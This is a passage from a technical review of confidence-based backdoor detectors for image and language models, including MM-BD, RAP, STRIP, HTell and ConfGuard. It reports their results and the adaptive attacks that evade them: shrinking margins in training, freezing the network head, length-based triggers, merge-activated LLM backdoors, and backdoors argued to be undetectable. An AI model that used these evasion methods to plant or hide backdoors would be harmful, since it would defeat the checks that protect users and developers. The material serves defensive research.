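| SCALE-UP | 74.4%, 33.3% | 53.4%, 28.8% |
| STRIP | 51.2%, 20.4% | 24.3%, 21.0% |

RPP and IBD-PSC clearly beat the two older tests. RPP succeeded with noise, including on 90.6% of WaNet samples at the milder imbalance, although noise failed in SCALE-UP. This may be because RPP measures changes in probability, which can reveal a difference even when the label stays the same. The two papers may also have used different amounts of noise.

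RPP's guarantee limits the false rejection rate to at most about 6% at these settings, but the measured averages are roughly twice that. A likely reason is that the guarantee requires the inspected and calibration images to be exchangeable, and the network was trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images.

The paper also reports two adaptive attacks. The first used a weak trigger and raised the poisoning rate to 10% to keep it effective. RPP detected 99.7% of those samples with balanced classes but only 46.5% when one class was 200 times as large as the others. The second mixed ordinary poisoned images with noisy triggered images that kept their correct labels, and RPP's detection rate fell from 90.0% to 59.7% with the same change in class balance.

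PSBD isn't in that comparison, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested it against 12 attacks, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 74% of poisoned samples on average. It caught about 97% across nine of the attacks, but only 14.1%, 2.6% and 0.2% for the clean-label attacks COMBAT, SIG and BAAT. For BAAT, it flagged 26% of the clean samples, a much higher rate than for the poisoned ones.

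PSBD's averages on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were 55% and 53%. For WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, it caught 4.3% of samples at a 1% poisoning rate, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 95.9% at a 10% rate. The gap is consistent with the difficulty of choosing a dropout rate when few samples are poisoned. A shortage of clean images might have contributed on CIFAR-10, where PSBD had 300 instead of its usual 2,500, but on the other two data sets it had slightly more than usual.

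SCR, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, caught more than 99.5% of poisoned samples on average on all three data sets and wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean ones. It examines internal features rather than the stability of predictions. It approximates each sample's features by a weighted average of the features of 30 clean images from the same class, then subtracts that average. If many samples in a class have remainders that point in the same direction, SCR treats the class as suspect and flags the samples furthest along that direction. The method assumes that the attacker has a single target class, whose remainders stand out from those of the other classes. When it didn't compare classes, it wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean samples.

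## Can a backdoored model be recognised before deployment by its confidence?

A model's confidence can sometimes reveal a backdoor before deployment, but results vary widely. MM-BD, which searches a model for abnormally large margins, recognised 91% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models in its designers' experiments and 32% in a later benchmark by another team. A newer test recognises about 99%, but an attacker who knows about it can easily evade it. A proof shows that no efficient test can work for one simple kind of network, given a widely held assumption about which problems are hard to compute. All these tests examine the model itself, so a defender can run them before it classifies any real inputs.

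### Searching for the largest margin

A defender who has a model's weights but no images can still find out how strongly an input could favour each class. MM-BD does this for every class c in turn:

1. Start with 30 images made of random pixels.
2. Improve each image by gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the margin of c, while keeping them within the allowed range.
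3. Stop when the margin hardly changes any more, and record the largest of the 30 margins as r_c.

Wang and colleagues maximise the margin because maximising the logit alone causes false alarms. In a clean Tiny ImageNet classifier, the input with the highest "plunger" logit also had a high "drumstick" logit, possibly because the two objects look alike, so its margin was small. When many classes have lookalikes, a class without one has an unusually large margin even if the model has no backdoor.

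The repetition of the trigger should give the target class an unusually large r_c. To decide what counts as unusual, MM-BD sets aside the largest value, r_max, and fits a Gamma distribution to the values of the other K − 1 classes. It then computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

where H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below r. If p is below 0.05, MM-BD flags the model and names the class with the largest margin as the target. With ten classes, H = 0.999 gives p = 1 − 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.009, so MM-BD flags the model. H = 0.99 gives p ≈ 0.086, and the model passes. The exponent allows for the number of classes, since the largest of many ordinary values is bound to be fairly large. With 200 classes, even H = 0.999 gives a p of only 0.18.

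### Results in the original experiments

The table shows the share of clean models that MM-BD wrongly flagged, followed by the share of backdoored models it detected. A detection counts only if MM-BD also named the right target class. The attacker poisoned images from every class except the target, or from ten classes on Tiny ImageNet. Each figure is based on 30 models, or 10 if marked with an asterisk.

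| Data set | Clean models flagged | Chessboard | Single pixel | Noise patch | Plain patch | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 60%* | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100%* |
| GTSRB | 10% | 73% | 100% | 100%* | 87% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0%* | – | – | 90%* | – | – |

Triggers that worked on only one source class were harder to find, with detection rates between 77% and 90% on CIFAR-10. MM-BD also detected all ten models with warped triggers and eight of ten with triggers that varied by image.

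Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, needs clean samples, unlike MM-BD. It uses them to reconstruct, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class. In the same experiments, it detected 97% of CIFAR-10 models with the noise patch but only 37% of those with the single pixel, and it also flagged 43% of clean models. It took about five minutes per model, compared with 27 seconds for MM-BD.

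If every class is a target, MM-BD has no ordinary classes to compare with, so its p-value is uninformative. Wang and colleagues trained ten such models and found that their margins were still almost perfectly separable from those of clean models. However, a defender would need clean models to set a threshold on the margins, and MM-BD is designed for defenders who don't have any.

### False alarms

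A threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms on about 5% of clean models, but MM-BD flagged 4 of 30 on CIFAR-10. MM-BD fits only nine values there, and leaving out the largest makes the fitted distribution too narrow when the model is clean, which lowers p. Tightening the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but reduced detection from 91% to 82%.

GTSRB has 43 classes, so a shortage of values can't be the whole explanation there. Wang and colleagues suspect its uneven class sizes, which can cause the same anomaly in a clean model. When nine classes had 1,000 images each and the truck class had more, MM-BD worked with a moderate surplus of trucks but not with a severe one. Trainers often compensate for imbalance by sampling the rarer classes more heavily, but a buyer may not know whether the trainer did so.

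A natural feature can also act like a trigger. Suppose every training photograph of one class came from the same agency and had its logo in the corner. The network could learn the logo as a shortcut to that class, and adding the logo to other pictures might then change their predicted class. Nobody planted this "intrinsic backdoor", but the logo repeats across training images just as a planted trigger does. Wang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic backdoors explain MM-BD's weaker results on point clouds (three-dimensional scans of objects), where it flagged two of ten clean models and missed three of ten backdoored ones. They say ruling out such cases in general is still an open problem. The alarm might still be useful to a buyer, since an outsider could exploit the logo too.

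Someone could also cause a false alarm on purpose. The researchers trained a clean model with a reward for a large truck margin, and it had a normal accuracy of 91.4% but a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

### An attacker who shrinks the margin

Wang and colleagues also built an attack against their own test. It assumes an attacker who controls training and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

β × (largest achievable margin of the target class)

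Before each weight update, the attacker has to search for the input with the largest margin, just as the defender would. With β = 10⁻⁴, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor, but clean accuracy and attack success fell moderately. One epoch of this fine-tuning took 62 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all 60 epochs of ordinary training.

A stronger version also raises the margins of the other nine classes, so that the target class no longer stands out. With β = 10⁻⁵, it gave a clean accuracy of 88.8%, an attack success rate of 96% and a p-value of 0.34. The clean accuracy is about 2.5 points lower than for ordinary backdoored models, and one epoch took 642 minutes.

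Wang and colleagues present this computing time of 642 minutes as an obstacle, but it is less than 11 hours, which seems short for an attacker who means to distribute the model widely. The paper's reviewers listed the lack of robustness to adaptive attacks among their concerns, and the researchers accepted the review as written. The attack requires control of training, so someone who can only contribute poisoned data cannot use it. It also shows that a backdoor can work without an abnormal margin.

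### Capping the activations

The companion repair, MM-BM, limits how strongly each neuron can respond. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches at most 3 on clean images and 20 on triggered ones, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the target logit. Capping the activation at 4 has no effect on clean images but lowers the target logit of triggered ones by up to 16.

MM-BM chooses the caps by minimising both their size and the squared difference between the capped and original logits on a small clean set. It adjusts the balance between them to keep accuracy on that set at or above 95%, and it does not change the model's weights. With 20 images per class, it reduced the noise patch's success rate from 99.9% to 1.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.6%. It also reduced the basic margin-shrinking attack's average success rate to 2.3%.

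The original activation clipping method did almost nothing against the chessboard trigger, which still succeeded 99.5% of the time, because that trigger raises many activations slightly instead of a few by a lot. A follow-up by the same team, *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), chooses caps that directly limit the largest achievable margin of every class. This reduced the chessboard's success rate to 26% on average, although the rate varied greatly between models. The repair took about 274 seconds, compared with 25 for the original.

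They then kept both networks and compared them on each incoming image. If capping reduces an image's margin by an abnormal amount, the system treats the image as triggered. This lowered the chessboard's success rate to 0.45%. It also worked against an attacker who trained the network to keep triggered activations below the caps. At the attack's strongest setting, 53% of triggered images got past the caps alone, but only 2.3% got past the comparison. The attack itself had reduced clean accuracy to 78%.

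An operator can apply these repairs without first deciding whether a model has a backdoor, but they reduced the accuracy of clean models from 91.4% to 87.5% with the new caps alone and to 89.0% with the comparison.

### DTInspector

Wang, Yao and colleagues based their detector, DTInspector, on the high confidence they measured on poisoned training samples. For each class, DTInspector takes the 50 most confident and the 50 least confident training samples that the model assigns to that class. It learns a small patch that changes the predictions of at least about 95% of the confident samples to any other class. It then applies the same patch to the unconfident samples and records the share whose predictions change, called the transfer ratio.

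Suppose "aeroplane" is the target class and the trigger is a square in the corner. Of the 50 images the network most confidently classifies as aeroplanes, most then show other things, such as horses or ships, with the square added. The easiest way to change these predictions is to cover the square, so that the network classifies the images as horses or ships again. The least confident samples are mostly real aeroplanes without the square, so covering that corner changes few of their predictions and the transfer ratio is low.

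A clean class has no single mark that a patch could cover, so to change the network's answer on 50 clear pictures of frogs, the patch has to contain a pattern strong enough to override frog features in general. That pattern will also override them in pictures where the network was already unsure, so the transfer ratio is high.

DTInspector measures how far each class's ratio is from the median. Suppose ten classes have ratios of 0.30, 0.92, 0.94, 0.94, 0.96, 0.96, 0.98, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00. The median is 0.96, and the median distance from it is 0.02. With the usual scaling, the class at 0.30 has an anomaly index of about 22, far above the threshold of 3.5. If nine ratios were 1.00 and one was 0.95, the median distance would be zero and the index for the class at 0.95 would be infinite. To avoid flagging such small differences, DTInspector passes any model whose ratios all exceed 90%.

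DTInspector gave the right answer for 16 of 17 combinations of attack and data set. The exception was a trigger that imitates a reflection on photographs of faces. It covers the middle of the face, where a patch also changes the predictions for clean faces. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 × 32 pixels, DTInspector still detected a 22 × 22 square, whereas Neural Cleanse failed on squares of 13 × 13 and larger. However, the main results include only four clean models, too few to tell much about false alarms. Two of the detections on traffic signs were also narrow, with indices of 3.66 and 3.7.

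An attacker can try to avoid detection by poisoning fewer samples. With 35 poisoned images out of 50,000, the attack succeeded 72% of the time and DTInspector still detected it. With 30, the attack succeeded 66% of the time and DTInspector missed it.

DTInspector needs the training data because it uses the poisoned samples to find the trigger, so a buyer with only the weights cannot use it.

### The contest and head random probing

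Margin tests were tried under harder conditions in the Rayan AI Contest, where teams had to sort clean from backdoored models within one minute each, using 1% of the training data as clean samples. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, December 2025) reports that ordinary MM-BD reached about 60% accuracy. The team's own version reached 78% and came second, one point behind the winner.

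Their version starts with real images instead of random pixels and passes them through the first block of the network. It then adjusts the resulting activations, rather than the pixels, to raise the confidence of each class. It replaces the Gamma distribution with an exponential one and counts a p-value below 0.08 as a detection. They chose the distribution and the block by trying the alternatives. The method also loses MM-BD's main convenience, which is not needing clean images.

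*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that tests only the head, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into logits. HTell feeds random vectors into the head, averages the probability of each class over all the vectors, and flags the model if any average exceeds a threshold. The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, so random vectors land there more often. In one experiment, the threshold was 0.179 for ten classes and 0.081 for 43 classes, compared with averages of 0.1 and 0.023 if the probability were spread equally across the classes.

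HTell needs no images or gradient ascent and takes about 13 milliseconds per model. It detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. But Yu and colleagues had to train another 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the distribution of the random vectors and the threshold for each architecture. Anyone testing an unfamiliar architecture would have to repeat this.

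They also tested MM-BD on a smaller selection of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. It detected 35.1% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the clean ones, even though they had retuned its threshold. The selection includes many attacks that Wang and colleagues never tried, but MM-BD also did badly on simple ones. In a separate test of patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it detected 25% of the backdoored ResNet-18 models. In the original tests on that architecture, it had detected every noise patch used against all classes. The poisoning rate doesn't seem to explain the difference, because MM-BD found only 5 of 16 backdoored models at 1%, the original rate for patches. The teams used different optimisers, which might affect the margins, but neither tested this. The 60% in the contest also suggests that the original results don't carry over well to models trained by other people.

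An attacker who controls training can easily evade HTell by training a clean model, freezing its head, and then training only the rest of the network on poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, this reduced HTell's detection rate to 10.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.19 points. Feeding in HTell's random vectors one block earlier raised detection to 92.1%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block too.

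### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These evasions raise the question of whether a better test could always catch up. For one kind of network, the answer is no. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, summarise a proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. In a clean network, each neuron's weights come from a standard normal distribution with covariance I. The attacker draws them from one with covariance

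I + θνν^⊤

where ν is a secret direction with few non-zero entries and θ is the amount of extra variance along it. Adding a multiple of ν to an input activates the backdoor.

Finding such a direction is a version of sparse principal component analysis, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve in the relevant range. If so, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of network much better than by guessing, even with access to all the weights. This limit would apply to every test in this section, including margin searches. The proof does not cover networks whose hidden layers have learned from data, and it does not show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable.

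Eggen and colleagues adapt the idea to two modern designs, ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer. They add a linear layer before the output, train the network, and find the direction in that layer that best separates a source class from a target class. They strengthen the weights along a sparse version of this direction, then merge the added layer into the output layer so the architecture looks normal. They then optimise a faint input pattern that pushes images along the strengthened direction.

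On CIFAR-10, the pattern made the backdoored ResNet-18 classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the clean model. Clean accuracy fell from 94% to 91% with the backdoor. In some other cases, the backdoor made the pattern only slightly more effective. In the Vision Transformer, the pattern for making cars look like trucks to the model worked 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it, so most of its success came from a weakness the clean model already had.

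Undetectability is a conjecture for these networks. Eggen and colleagues argue that training leaves many strong directions in the weights, and that a defender couldn't tell a planted one from a learned one. They assume that the defender has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one, and that θ is small, though they can't yet say how small. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights of trained networks, which nobody has. They mention a 2026 preprint by Choudhary and colleagues that offers a proof for pretrained classifiers, but that proof compares the backdoored weights with clean weights with random noise added, not with the clean weights themselves.

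Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors that Eggen and colleagues planted, but they did not try MM-BD or HTell. HTell would be an especially interesting test because their attack changes only the output layer, which is the part HTell examines. However, HTell must be calibrated on clean models, so even if it found the backdoors, that would not contradict the conjecture.

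## How do confidence tests work on text?

Confidence tests on text replace or add words and measure how much the prediction changes. When a language model generates text, a test can instead track the model's confidence in each word. STRIP's image blending doesn't carry over directly because words can't be averaged the way pixels can.

The obvious way to perturb text is to replace words, but it is hard to know how many to replace. A test that replaces many words may remove the trigger, which can be a single word, and may leave gibberish, on which the network's confidence is hard to predict. If the test replaces only a few words, a clean text keeps its meaning, and the network's prediction may be as stable on it as on a triggered text.

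### STRIP with replaced words

In 2019 Gao and colleagues adapted STRIP to text. They kept the entropy score and threshold but changed how the test alters each copy of the input. For each copy, they drew another text from a clean held-out set and ranked its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words common in that text but rare in others. They then replaced 70% of the copy's words, at random positions, with the highest-ranked words.

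Gao and colleagues tested this on film reviews, which the network had to label positive or negative, and on complaints about financial products in ten categories. With only two classes, about half of the held-out reviews support the class that the network has already chosen, so their words hardly disturb the prediction. Drawing only from the opposite class worked much better:

| Data and network | Triggered texts missed at a 3% false rejection rate | At 1% |
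|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words from either class | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Reviews, words from the opposite class | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Complaints, recurrent network | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.1% |

(The abstract gives an average of 1.1% for text at the 3% setting. That matches the second and fourth rows, and including the third raises it to 1.9%.)

The triggers in these tests were long, with seven words scattered through a 100-word review or ten through a 150-word complaint. After STRIP replaces 70% of the words, a copy still contains at least one of seven trigger words about 92% of the time. A copy would keep a one-word trigger only 30% of the time, and otherwise the network receives ordinary text.

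Gao and colleagues tried shorter triggers on the complaints, and STRIP generally missed more of them. They argued that an attacker who wants a high success rate would still be caught, because a one-word trigger succeeded only 70% of the time in their tests, compared with 98% for two words. But later researchers achieved success rates above 95% with a single word against BERT, a widely used pretrained language network.

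### RAP trains a word of its own

Those researchers, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, proposed a test that removes nothing. It puts one extra word at the start of a text and measures how far the probability of a chosen class falls. The word is meant to cause a clear drop on clean text and almost none on triggered text. (RAP stands for "robustness-aware perturbation".)

The defender first chooses a protected class, the one an attacker would most want the network to predict, such as "not spam" for a spam filter. The defender also picks a rare word, such as a meaningless string of letters. A text network represents each word with a list of numbers called an embedding, and RAP trains only the rare word's embedding. The other weights don't change, so predictions on texts without that word stay the same.

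Let p(x) be the probability of the protected class for a text x, and let d(x) be the amount by which that probability falls when the rare word is added. Training minimises the average, over clean texts from the protected class, of

λ · max(0, c_low − d(x)) + max(0, d(x) − c_up)

The first term penalises drops below c_low and the second penalises drops above c_up. Yang and colleagues used λ = 1, c_low = 0.1 and c_up = 0.3, so a text with a drop between 0.1 and 0.3 adds nothing to the loss. The upper bound matters because a word strong enough to overturn every clean prediction might also weaken triggered ones. The defender has no triggered texts to train on, so the objective cannot directly keep their drops small.

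The threshold also comes from clean text. Suppose the defender has 1,000 clean positive reviews and accepts a false rejection rate of 1%. RAP sorts their drops and uses the tenth smallest as the threshold, say 0.06. It then checks each new review that the network labels positive. Here are four with invented probabilities:

| Review | Probability of "positive", before and after | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
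| Clean, enthusiastic | 0.98, 0.76 | 0.22 | Accepted |
| Clean, lukewarm | 0.71, 0.58 | 0.13 | Accepted |
| Clean, unusually emphatic | 0.999, 0.955 | 0.044 | Wrongly flagged |
| Negative, with the trigger | 0.9999, 0.998 | 0.002 | Flagged |

If the threshold comes out negative, Yang and colleagues advise raising λ and training the word again.

### Why triggered text resists the extra word

Yang and colleagues attribute the resistance to repeating the trigger in training, which teaches the network to ignore the surrounding text. They checked this by putting a trigger word among 200 random words. The network still chose the target class at least 99.5% of the time.

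Saturation also helps RAP distinguish triggered text from clean text. In the invented example, the rare word reduces the enthusiastic review's margin by 2.7 and the triggered review's by 3.0, but the triggered review's probability falls only about a hundredth as far because its margin was so large to begin with. RAP can therefore work even if the rare word affects the logits of clean and triggered text equally.

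Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a suitable word exists. Suppose an embedding change of size s lowers the protected class's probability by at least δ on every clean text in that class. Let b be a distance that texts from other classes can move without the network assigning them to the protected class. When the network is almost certain about triggered texts, the change lowers that probability on them by at most about 1.5s/b, so the test works if 1.5s/b is less than δ. For δ = 0.1, s must be less than a fifteenth of b.

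The experiments are better evidence than the proof, because the proof relies on linear approximations of the network and Yang and colleagues did not measure s or b. They argue that the condition is easy to meet because other researchers have found tiny changes that fool a network on almost any input.

### RAP's results

Yang and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP and ONION, a defence that deletes words whose removal makes a text much more predictable to a language model. They used three kinds of trigger: a natural sentence, a rare word, and a rare word whose backdoor was planted by changing only its embedding. The target class was "positive" for the three sets of reviews and "inoffensive" for the two sets of online comments.

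Each cell gives the share of triggered texts missed by STRIP, ONION and RAP, in that order, at a target false rejection rate of 1%:

| Data set | Sentence | Rare word | Rare word, embedding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 27.8%, 99.2%, 1.4% | 3.9%, 7.7%, 0.2% | 1.1%, 6.6%, 0.5% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 31.0%, 99.5%, 0.1% | 31.4%, 3.5%, 0% | 48.0%, 3.6%, 0.02% |
| Amazon (products) | 1.4%, 100%, 0% | 5.1%, 4.8%, 0.01% | 23.0%, 5.4%, 0.1% |
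| Twitter (comments) | 29.9%, 93.6%, 0.03% | 10.7%, 52.2%, 0% | 87.9%, 55.9%, 0.2% |
| Jigsaw (comments) | 82.8%, 98.7%, 0.1% | 72.8%, 27.7%, 0% | 68.8%, 27.2%, 9.7% |

RAP beat the other methods everywhere, even at its one clear weak spot on Jigsaw. Its actual false rejection rates on new text ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%.

ONION hardly ever found the sentence trigger, because an ordinary remark about seeing a film with friends contains no odd words to delete. It also performed poorly on offensive comments. Swear words are rare enough that ONION may delete them along with the trigger, and the comment then looks inoffensive because the swear words are gone.

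STRIP did badly even though Yang and colleagues chose the best replacement rate for each attack, which a defender could not do without triggered text. The best rates ranged from 5% to 70%. On Jigsaw they were 60% or 70%, so most copies would have lost a one-word trigger.

RAP also requires much less computation. It needs two predictions per text, compared with 21 for STRIP when it uses 20 copies. ONION rescores the text with each word removed, which takes more than 200 passes through a language model for a typical film review.

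Many users train a downloaded model further on their own data before using it. Yang and colleagues lowered the two bounds to 0.05 and 0.2 for this case because further training may weaken the backdoor. At the 1% setting, RAP missed between 0% and 2.2% of texts with a trigger sentence. It missed between 0.6% and 8.9% for RIPPLES, an attack designed to survive further training.

### What RAP's defender has to choose

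RAP is useless if the defender protects a class other than the attacker's target, because it checks only texts that the network assigns to the protected class. The target is easy to guess for a spam filter but not for a ten-topic news classifier. Yang and colleagues suggest protecting each class in turn, which would take ten trained words for the news classifier.

RAP also requires clean examples from each protected class and the ability to change an embedding, so a customer who can only send queries can't use it. An attacker who controls training might also prevent the word RAP adds from lowering the model's confidence on clean text.

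Clean text is enough to set the false rejection rate, but not to predict how many triggered texts the test will accept. *SAFER* (2026) presents a defence that aims to control the false acceptance rate instead, without using examples of triggered text. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not hold exactly for a small sample.

### When the trigger is the length of the text

Defences that search for or replace suspicious words rely on the trigger being in the words. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep track of each token's position. The attacker collects ordinary texts above a chosen length, such as 90 tokens or more, and changes their labels. The model then learns to give the attacker's answer to any text that is long enough. In the paper,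 90 poisoned samples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

Wen and colleagues tested a version of STRIP that adds words instead of replacing them. It combines each of 15 copies with a random text of about 60 tokens and computes the entropy of the first token that the model generates. They ran it on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that they had trained to classify news articles, with 50 inputs in each range of lengths:

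| Input length (tokens) | Mean entropy, clean model | Mean entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

An input of 30 tokens grows to about 90, right at the trigger's threshold, and the two models have similar entropies. An input of 68 tokens grows to about 128, which activates the backdoor almost every time, and the entropy collapses. Entropy declines gradually between these input lengths, probably because the added texts vary in length and the model hasn't learned a perfectly sharp threshold.

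All the inputs in the table are clean, since none is long enough to activate the backdoor. STRIP's additions lengthen them enough to activate it. The low entropy is therefore evidence that the model has a backdoor, but flagging a 68-token input as triggered would be a false alarm. Setting the threshold on clean inputs to the same model wouldn't help much, because the longer ones already have entropies close to zero, as triggered inputs should.

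Adding words can also hide a length trigger. If the backdoor works only at exactly 90 tokens or within a narrow range of lengths, adding 60 tokens makes the input too long to activate it, and the entropy may look normal. Replacing words one for one, as Gao and colleagues did, would keep the length roughly constant and might catch all these versions of the trigger, but Wen and colleagues did not test that.

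ONION weakened the length trigger somewhat, but only as a side effect of shortening inputs. At its most aggressive setting, it cut them from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, and attack success fell from 100% to 90.5%. Wen and colleagues suggest that defenders write similar inputs of different lengths and look for abrupt changes in behaviour.

### Runs of near-certain tokens

A language model writes by repeated classification. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and adds one token to the text. If the attacker's target is a fixed sentence, the backdoor can make the model overconfident about every token in that sentence.

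*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "sequence lock" and attributes it to repetition. In a training set of 10,000 samples with a 10% poisoning rate, the target sentence appears 3,000 times over three epochs, while each clean sample appears only three times. A clean answer usually has branch points, where several next words would fit, so the probability of the most likely one falls. The target sentence has no branch points because it continued the same way every time it appeared in training.

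Their detector, ConfGuard, keeps a single counter:

- If the most probable token has a probability above 0.99, add 1 to the counter.
- Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
- If the counter exceeds 10, flag the response and stop generating.

An alarm requires 11 near-certain tokens in a row, so 20 near-certain tokens with one at 0.7 in the middle would not raise one.

The false rejection rate depends heavily on how confident the model normally is. Suppose each token in a clean 50-token response has a 50% chance of being assigned a probability above 0.99, independently of the others. A run of 11 such tokens then occurs in about 1% of responses, but in nearly a quarter if the chance per token is 70%. Real tokens aren't independent, but the rate should be similarly sensitive.

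Wang and colleagues also tried a rule based on the combined probability of the tokens in the window. It had more false alarms, averaging 5% to 12% on three data sets, compared with 2% to 8% for the counter. A combined probability can hide a branch point. If nine tokens have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.92, their product is 0.92, which is higher than the 0.904 for ten tokens at 0.99, but the counter would reset at the tenth token.

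### ConfGuard's detection and false alarms

The main tests covered three open models and five attacks, each with a shell command as the target output. One attack inserted rare words, one used a particular sentence structure, and three rewrote the prompt in a style such as Shakespeare's. Each cell gives the average share of triggered responses caught, then the share of clean ones wrongly flagged:

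| Model | SIQA (social reasoning) | UltraChat (conversation) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8%, 9.4% | 99.7%, 3.8% | 97.7%, 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4%, 1.7% | 99.3%, 5.3% | 97.0%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7%, 1.4% | 98.8%, 6.0% | 94.1%, 18.6% |

ConfGuard's detection is excellent, but its false alarms are a problem. In the worst case, with Qwen on CommonsenseQA and a web link as the target, it wrongly flagged 60% of clean responses. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen CommonsenseQA or something similar during its original training.

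UltraChat is probably the best guide to ordinary use. On the other two data sets, the researchers trained the models to reply with a short sentence naming the chosen option, which leaves less room for a run of 11 tokens.

No single run length suited all three data sets. On SIQA and UltraChat, raising it to about 14 reduced false alarms with almost no loss of detection. On CommonsenseQA, detection started to fall when the length went above 9. Detection on CommonsenseQA also rose with the poisoning rate until that rate reached about 15%, whereas on the other two data sets it stayed near 100% as the rate varied.

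ConfGuard adds almost no delay. Responses took an average of 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 seconds without it. They took 13.12 seconds with CleanGen, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model. ConfGuard needs only the highest token probability at each step, so a customer can run it if the service reports that number.

### Short, familiar and varied outputs

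The counter cannot reach 11 if the attacker's entire output is one word. Wang and colleagues' three targets were a web link in a sentence, a hidden button for a web page, and the shell command, all long enough to produce a run. A trigger that lowers confidence, such as the one Zeng and colleagues planted, wouldn't produce a run either.

Text that the model has memorised may cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested this by running ConfGuard on 2,000 training samples from each data set. Average false rejection rates were between 0.6% and 9%, although one combination reached 32%, and they concluded that memorisation does not affect the method. But these samples appeared only two to five times in fine-tuning. A common software licence may appear thousands of times in a model's original training data, and a request to reproduce it could easily produce 11 near-certain tokens in a row.

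Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) object in *BackFlush* that ConfGuard becomes impractical with large vocabularies or when one trigger has several possible outputs, but they tested neither claim. The first is hard to understand, since ConfGuard doesn't search the vocabulary. The second depends on where the outputs differ. If a trigger leads to four equally likely sentences with different opening words, the first token has a probability of only 0.25. Once the model has chosen it, the rest of the sentence may be fixed, and ConfGuard can still find a run of high-confidence tokens. To prevent that, an attacker would need outputs that keep branching every few words.

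In October 2026, *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* reported an independent test of ConfGuard on a backdoor that stays dormant until someone merges the model's weights with those of other models. The attack makes the merged model behave unsafely, so the test used a version of ConfGuard adapted to look for unsafe behavior instead of a fixed string. Before merging, ConfGuard had an F1 score of zero on all three architectures, meaning it made no correct detections. It did detect the backdoors once merging had activated them. An output monitor can't find a backdoor that isn't yet affecting the outputs, so a developer would have to repeat the check on the merged model.

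Outputs with no fixed wording are even harder to test. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that steers conversations about technology towards a particular brand. Their detector uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The chance of acceptance is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If a triggered model gives a token a probability of 0.99 and a clean draft model gives it 0.02, the chance of acceptance is at most 0.03. A high rejection rate therefore suggests a backdoor.

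SpecGuard detected short fixed outputs with AUROCs between 0.929 and 0.974, and a backdoor that inserts a security flaw into otherwise normal code with an AUROC of 0.927. For the brand steering, SpecGuard's AUROC was 0.572, CleanGen's was 0.66, and that of a test of how predictable the prompt was came to 0.51. Wen and colleagues didn't include ConfGuard, but fluent replies that differ each time should have plenty of branch points.

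Low entropy is also an unreliable sign of an attack in models that write out their reasoning. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that monitors using entropy alone did little better than chance on two of its attacks, even though the hijacked reasoning followed a template and had low entropy.

*BackdoorAgent* (2026) applied CleanGen's analysis of token probabilities to agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Even when the backdoor controlled the agent, the tokens that served the attack had only a slightly higher average probability than the others, and the difference varied between tasks. The paper suggests that the reasoning, retrieved memories and tool results between the malicious steps weaken the signal.

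## Can poisoned labels be chosen to lower confidence on triggered inputs?

An attacker can choose labels that leave the target class only slightly ahead of the others, so the network misclassifies triggered inputs without assigning the target class a probability near 1. If the training process accepts probabilities as labels, this lowers attack success by less than a percentage point. Most data sets allow only one class per image, and with such labels the main published method needs several triggers at once to work reliably. Each added trigger restores some of the confidence.

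### How much confidence an attack needs

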